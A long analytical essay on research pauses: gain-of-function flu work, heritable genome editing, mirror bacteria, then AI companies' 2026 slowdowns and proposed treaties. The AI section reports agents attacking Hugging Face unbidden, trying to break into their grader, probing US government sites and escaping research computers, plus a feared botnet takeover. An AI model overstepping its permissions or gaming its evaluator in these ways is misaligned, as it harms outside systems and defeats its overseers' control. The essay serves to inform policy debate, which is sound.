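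In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily. The pause lasted a year, and nobody is known to have broken it. Governments spent the time writing rules on laboratory safety and funding. An American advisory board had wanted Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to leave important details out of their papers, but it changed its mind after they revised them, and both papers appeared in full during the pause. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. US-funded work had to wait until the United States settled its rules the following month. By then nobody had produced an agreed estimate of the danger or the benefits.

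The government ordered the next pause after accidents in its own laboratories. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. Consultants wrote a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits of the experiments. They could compare the danger of different experiments but could not reliably estimate how likely an accident was, partly because nobody kept good records of how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest projects. In 2018, reviewers approved two bird flu projects without announcing it.

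The limits of the 2014 pause were hard to apply. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause covered bat coronavirus experiments that it was funding in Wuhan, China, through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and NIH let the work continue on condition that it stop if the altered viruses grew much faster than the originals. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.

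A broader American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the pause would last until officials had developed a safer, more enforceable and more transparent policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

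The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It lists seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or making a vaccine less effective. Agencies may not fund work that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that merely might produce one needs a favourable recommendation from an independent review body. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the review system is in place and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. The suspension was supposed to last four months, but it could last twenty.

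Some scientists who want stricter rules dislike these ones. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended. About half are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of dangerous experiments, says the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology would prefer the government to spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

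Restrictions have spread to other work. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers say the ban conflicts with the network's purpose. Laboratories that take no federal money do not have to follow the July policy, and its drafters say that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

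### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that a child and that child's descendants inherit the change. It became practical after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of cutting DNA. Scientists worried that a misplaced cut could cause disease in people who had never agreed to the risk. Many also feared that parents would use the technique to choose their children's traits. Michael Sandel raised this objection, which would remain even if the technique were made safer.

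In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use. They supported laboratory research on embryos that nobody would implant. Their statement set a clear limit but had no legal force, and the organisers did not set a date for reviewing it or explain how anyone would recognise a consensus.

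He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV because their father carried the virus. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the girls gained little from the risk of editing. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knows whether the girls are resistant.

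Chinese guidelines already forbade what He Jiankui did. Investigators found that he had raised his own money and evaded supervision, and that someone had forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none made the plans public.

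In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal Nature for a global moratorium on births from edited embryos. They included Berg and two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They proposed that governments keep the moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad support at home. Laboratory research on embryos could continue.

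David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, disagreed with him about the proposed moratorium. He had led the 2015 summit, and said its organisers avoided the word "moratorium" because it suggested firm rules about what people could and could not do. Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR editing, preferred strict regulation, with no fixed period, until scientists and the public had resolved the open questions. Other critics asked who would enforce a moratorium and who would lift it.

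Both sides wanted clinics to wait, so in practice they disagreed mainly about whether a formal commitment would help. A moratorium might not have stopped He, who ignored the rules that already applied to him. But it might have given the scientists who knew about his plans somewhere to report them, and it would have made the 2015 statement harder to treat as advice.

No global moratorium followed, but national laws became stricter. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications to try it. Research that the 2015 statement allowed has made the danger clearer. In 2020 several groups reported that editing an embryo can delete large parts of a chromosome. No further births have been confirmed, but commercial interest is growing. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had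 raised nearly $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. Earlier that year, associations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can build one yet, and estimates of how long it would take range from 10 to 30 years.

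Biologists originally liked the idea of making mirror bacteria. According to Ornes, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at a workshop in February 2019 chose it as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make long-lasting drugs. The foundation made two grants that year worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). John Glass, who builds synthetic cells and attended the workshop, recalls that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

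Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, studied this danger with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists about the danger, and none could reassure him. A larger group, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, then spent months trying to disprove the danger and failed.

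In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Science, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues argue that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of species. They conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, and that funders should refuse to support attempts.

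The scientists object mainly to mirror bacteria themselves. They reject even those designed to die outside the laboratory, because someone else could remove the safeguard. They ask for no new limits on most work to build ordinary cells from scratch, or on making mirror molecules for research and medicine, which chemists can do without mirror bacteria. But they want to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins.

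Many institutions have since supported them. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not fund work leading to a mirror organism, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating one. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The American policy of July 2026 bars agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, though only in a footnote. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

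Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. Researchers can settle part of this dispute without building anything dangerous by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants for such work.

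They also disagree about where to set the limit. Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, would stop before building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that cells use to make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly easy. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. Sebastian Oehm, another author of the warning, argues that if the limit were just short of a living mirror cell, someone could create one by going only slightly past it.

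Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that waiting for a warning sign would be dangerous because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They advise the United States to commit to never building mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying to. This advice is easier to accept than similar advice about the hydrogen bomb was, because owning a mirror bacterium would not protect a country from someone else's. Kalra and colleagues still expect that people who doubt the danger, or who think they could control the organism as a weapon, might try to build it.

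### Why some stops held

The table gives a rough judgment of each stop on five conditions that might explain the results.

| Stop | Groups able to do the work | Substitutes | Boundary | Funders' control | Profit | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few | Some | Clear | Strong | Distant | Yes |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Few | Disputed | Clear | Strong | Distant | Yes |
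| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Few | Disputed | Vague | Strong for federal money | Distant | Yes, with exemptions |
| US order, since 2025 | More | Varied | Vague | Strong for federal money | Mostly distant | So far |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Many | Usually | Clear | Weak | Closer | No |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | None yet | Yes | Clear only for whole organisms | Strong | Distant | Untested |

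The number of groups matters because a single group can break a stop, as with the optimistic teams in the unilateralist's curse. If each group able to do the work has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the stop in any year, the chance of a breach in one year is about 2 percent with 20 groups. With 500 groups over three years, it is 78 percent, even though each group is just as trustworthy. The signatories of 1974 had to maintain their stop for only seven months. The 2015 statement had no end date, and many fertility clinics have or could acquire the skills and equipment needed to edit an embryo.

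People lose less from a pause when they can get the result they want another way. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos instead of editing them. But a substitute does little to deter someone who wants to be first. He Jiankui edited embryos even though sperm washing would have kept the fathers from passing HIV to their children.

A clear boundary did not deter him either, but it left no doubt that he had crossed it, and Chinese authorities acted within weeks. NIH and EcoHealth, by contrast, were still arguing years later about whether anyone had broken the conditions. Clear limits also protect harmless work. The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, so biologists could carry on with the rest. Under the 2025 order, tuberculosis researchers lost their funding without knowing whether their work would count as dangerous.

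Funders can enforce a stop without inspecting laboratories, but only on people who need their money. Most recombinant DNA and flu researchers depended on public grants. He Jiankui did not, and neither does a company with private investors.

Commercial rewards put pressure on even well-meaning scientists. In 1977, when several groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe enough. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with certified DNA. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, the first large company in the field, in 1976. If the technique had already promised large profits in 1974, he and Cohen might have found it harder to sign the letter.

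These explanations are plausible, but four cases cannot prove them. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a new and difficult technique usually has few practitioners, public funding and no commercial product. Genome editing lacked several conditions at once, so nobody can tell which missing condition mattered most, or whether He's character mattered more than any of them. The cases are also famous. Berg's decision to put off his own experiment attracted little notice, and there may be many similar decisions that no one recorded.

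It is even harder to tell whether a pause was needed. The lack of any known disaster from recombinant DNA is weak evidence either way. If the true chance of a serious accident was one in a thousand per year, a seven-month pause would have had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of preventing one. For virus research, a reliable count of laboratory mistakes and near misses would be better evidence. The consultants of 2014 to 2017 needed such a count, but nobody had kept one.

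## What have AI developers said and done about slowing down?

AI companies lack most of the conditions that helped biologists keep their agreements. They depend on private investors instead of public grants, and large profits are close. Several can train a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Even so, in 2026 two leading companies stopped some of their work, and the head of one asked governments to slow the whole industry.

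### From an open letter to a petition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

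No leading laboratory agreed to the pause, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against the letter. Ng thought that a pause would delay valuable uses in education and health care, and that only governments could enforce one. Other critics, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, said the signatories worried about imagined future systems and neglected the harm AI was already doing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own limits on risk and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

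A second statement from the institute, in October 2025, was stricter. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. They set no end date, so the ban could last indefinitely.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still opposed a general slowdown, arguing that authoritarian states would carry on if companies in democratic countries stopped. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asked for limited rules and said that much more forceful action should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". A critic replied in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, comparing his fear of a Chinese lead with his own list of dangers, which included tools that any government could misuse,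 such as swarms of armed drones and surveillance of everything anyone does. By June he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Over the summer, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into real outside systems during tests by several companies. In July, more than 1,100 people working in AI signed a petition. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes it as asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the petition. Asking for the means to slow down is a smaller request than asking for a pause, which probably made it easier for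 the signatories' employers to agree.

In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, issued a public warning, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. Coxon later spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. The first of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. He thought this had begun across the industry, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

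Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July a large group of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The economic damage was small and nobody was hurt. But he thought a more capable group with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

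That forecast expresses a worry and isn't based on a calculation. It assumes that agents will become more capable without becoming better behaved. The attack is still useful evidence because it was a near failure, like the erosion of the space shuttle's seals.

Amodei's change of mind is also consistent with what he wrote in January, when he said what evidence would justify stronger action. Some of that evidence emerged over the summer. Waiting for it was risky, however, because it came from an attack on a real company. If the first clear sign of danger had been worse, people might not have had time to respond.

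Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have said how to use the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. This fits the earlier finding that the value of a pause depends on what people learn or build during it. But some of the work did not need stronger models. The 2023 signatories asked for shared safety rules and outside audits, and Amodei now proposes much the same things.

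His plan has three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check on the other. He wrote that none of this meant halting model training.

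In January, the prospect that authoritarian states would keep developing AI was a reason not to slow down, but in September it became a reason to take the third step as well as the first two. The plan therefore allows a slowdown to begin before China agrees to one, as long as the American lead lasts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for a slowdown, warning that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. In late September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

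### OpenAI's pauses

By then OpenAI had already halted part of its internal work on Astra, a model much better than earlier ones at attacking computer systems, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 8 August 2026). Ten days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own rules on dangerous abilities. OpenAI planned to secure its research computers, do more alignment research, and monitor more of the reasoning that models write out before they act. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a pause in frontier training.

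A second pause followed on 25 September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents did things nobody had asked them to do while searching American government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education database, although they gathered only public information. In another, they took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

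Three days later OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's researchers worried about what it might do without permission.

These decisions had commercial costs, and in August a limit OpenAI had written down beforehand helped trigger one. But the terms for ending them were much weaker. In its September statement, OpenAI did not name the safeguards it was waiting for, and it had to satisfy only itself.

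### Twice the speed and a six-week delay

Amodei's company, Anthropic, was speeding up while he called for a slower pace. Staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, worked there for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that AI was helping the company improve its models considerably faster.

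Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4.

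The popular claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled is therefore a fair summary of an uncertain estimate. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily tell whether an answer is right. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

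Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment where evidence matters most.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief run a copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

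Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others from the teams that make its models more capable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. Anthropic also would not use a new frontier model for research on making models more capable during the first 14 days after training it.

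Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where each model builds its successor without people taking part in the work or understanding it. He also proposed letting governments block a model if its developer had not made it safe enough for its abilities.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead that size. Anthropic stopped only pretraining and continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

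Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much each step would slow the arrival of more powerful AI. The six-week delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it from now on, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

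A short wait can matter more than a longer delay because it would apply to each new model. The delay happens once, and researchers keep improving their methods during it, so the run that starts in January will be better. The wait would keep each new model from helping to build the next. Researchers could still use the previous model during those days, so each wait would set them back by less than its full length. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. They also assume that the wait would cover every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps.

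The delay looks even smaller at the speed that METR measured. A company working at twice its former pace could stop all research for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as it used to.

Some people doubted Anthropic's motive for pausing. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Others answered that moving so many researchers was expensive and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise suggests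 that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the business much, but it is weak evidence because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had also been circulating that weekend.

Amodei defends staying in the race as a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front sets standards that others copy. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that other companies copy the speed as well as the standards, and that the standards are still far too low.

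Whether Anthropic's participation in the race makes the world safer depends on the size of each effect. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does, and Anthropic has an even chance of winning. Staying in the race then raises the overall chance from 60 to 70 percent. But if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and that lowers both figures by more than 10 points, the world would be safer if Anthropic left the race. Nobody has measured either effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

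### An enforced international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think no company can make superintelligence safe by slowing down a little. They want governments to stop the work everywhere. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It sets out how this could work.

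The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and invite others to join. Members would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor runs above 10²². By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, so the ban would also prevent training some models weaker than the best ones of 2023. People could keep using existing models.

Governments would enforce the limit by tracking the specialised chips that AI training needs. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023, into registered buildings that inspectors could monitor. A hidden group of 16 H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. Few companies can make advanced chips, so new chips are easier to track than software.

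A limit on calculations becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train better models with fewer calculations. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. This goes further than the biologists' moratoriums, and it limits knowledge as well as products. States could respond to cheating with sanctions and, as a last resort, by destroying the chips. The halt would last until people could develop AI without the dangers that prompted the halt.

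Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that people can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not get it first. Supporters of a halt reply that a superintelligence nobody can control would be just as deadly whichever country built it, so China's leaders have their own reason to stop. Inspections would mean that the countries did not have to trust each other. This argument works only if both governments believe in the danger, and President Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. Enforcing a treaty by force could also start the kind of conflict the treaty was meant to prevent.

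Lifland's position lies between the two. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot be enough. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

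The proposals and pauses differ most in what would end them.

| Proposal or pause | Who stops | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months pass |
| Statement, October 2025 | Everyone | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training its latest models | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
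| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining its next model | January, if Anthropic is satisfied |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Member states | Large training runs and some research | Development can proceed without the dangers |

The two company pauses are the only ones anyone has carried out, and the only ones in which the developer alone decides when to resume.

### The case against slowing down

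Opponents of a slowdown often start by pointing to China. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported an argument between Amodei and David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. He said models would have to wait in line for approval, and that China would not accept the same constraints.

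This objection is stronger if the lead is small. Trump said in September that America was ahead of China "by a lot", and a country with a long lead can give up some of it for safety. If the lead is only six months, a 90-day wait could use up half of it, although the actual loss would be smaller because other work would continue. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Part of Anthropic's delay also serves national security directly, because a company loses its lead if a rival steals its model's weights.

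Other critics worry about competition, because an agreed slowdown helps the leading company by giving its rivals less chance to catch up. Amodei promises that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, but a smaller competitor might object to exactly that. People have accused him of seeking regulation that would protect Anthropic. According to The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company except Anthropic had signed a letter days before the July petition urging the government to protect open-source AI, which anyone can download. This suspicion is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the rules, though it is not evidence that the danger is invented.

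Amodei is also concerned about what a delay would mean for patients. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would eventually save everyone who now dies, a six-week delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it cut the risk of a disaster that kills everyone by at least about 0.09 percentage points. If the delay is two or three days, as Lifland's model suggests, a cut of about 0.005 points would be enough. An international halt that delayed AI by years would have to reduce the risk far more. The harm from delay also depends on benefits that are still to come, and Amodei wrote in August that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

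Some critics think the danger is overstated. They note that the attacks of 2026 did little damage, that companies found and disclosed them, and that the worst forecasts depend on agents that do not exist yet. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu similarly complained that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on analogies instead of evidence. The events of the summer weakened this criticism without refuting it. Agents disregarded their instructions and attacked real systems, so critics can no longer call such behavior hypothetical. But the claim that later agents could do so on a scale nobody could stop is still a forecast.

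### What the pauses did for preparation

A pause is useful if people use it to develop whatever part of preparation is missing, whether that is understanding, prediction, containment, response or an institution that can refuse to go ahead.

The companies' pauses helped most with containment. OpenAI set out to secure its research computers after its agents escaped from them, and Anthropic set out to protect its model weights. Engineers know how to do much of this work, and a few weeks can make a difference. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. This matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

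Some of the staff Anthropic is reassigning will work on alignment, but six weeks is too short to produce the theory of artificial minds that Soares says is missing. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence about the company's speed. If that uncertainty keeps developers from agreeing on how fast they are going, they will struggle to say how much time they need.

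Prediction improved in one respect, because OpenAI had decided in advance what level of hacking ability would be dangerous and acted on early signs that Astra had reached it. But such limits are useful only if tests can show when a model has crossed them, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

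OpenAI has introduced a system for tracking, investigating and disclosing AI failures, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting them. OpenAI warned the government agencies whose websites its agents had misused in the summer, but the public did not learn of those incidents until late September.

The last part is the weakest, because no outsider had to agree before OpenAI resumed training, and none will have to agree before Anthropic starts its next run in January. People inside a developer can sometimes refuse, as when OpenAI's safety staff persuaded the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they work for the company they are checking. The officers who could cancel a test at Bikini likewise worked for the programme developing the bomb.

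## What does responsible conduct require of researchers, and who should decide?

Whether AI companies should set the terms of their own pauses depends on what researchers owe the people their work could harm and who else should have a say.

### Answering for errors

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot do their work without making ethical judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A drug maker needs to be very sure that a medicine does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but a factory can be much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed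 to be, before they tested the atomic bomb, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is, and whoever has to act can weigh the consequences. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to monkeys but not to children, so no single standard of proof suits every use. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted that 90 percent is the right figure.

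Researchers also make many judgments before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, cites a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours may lead to needless regulation, and leaving them out may let people be poisoned.

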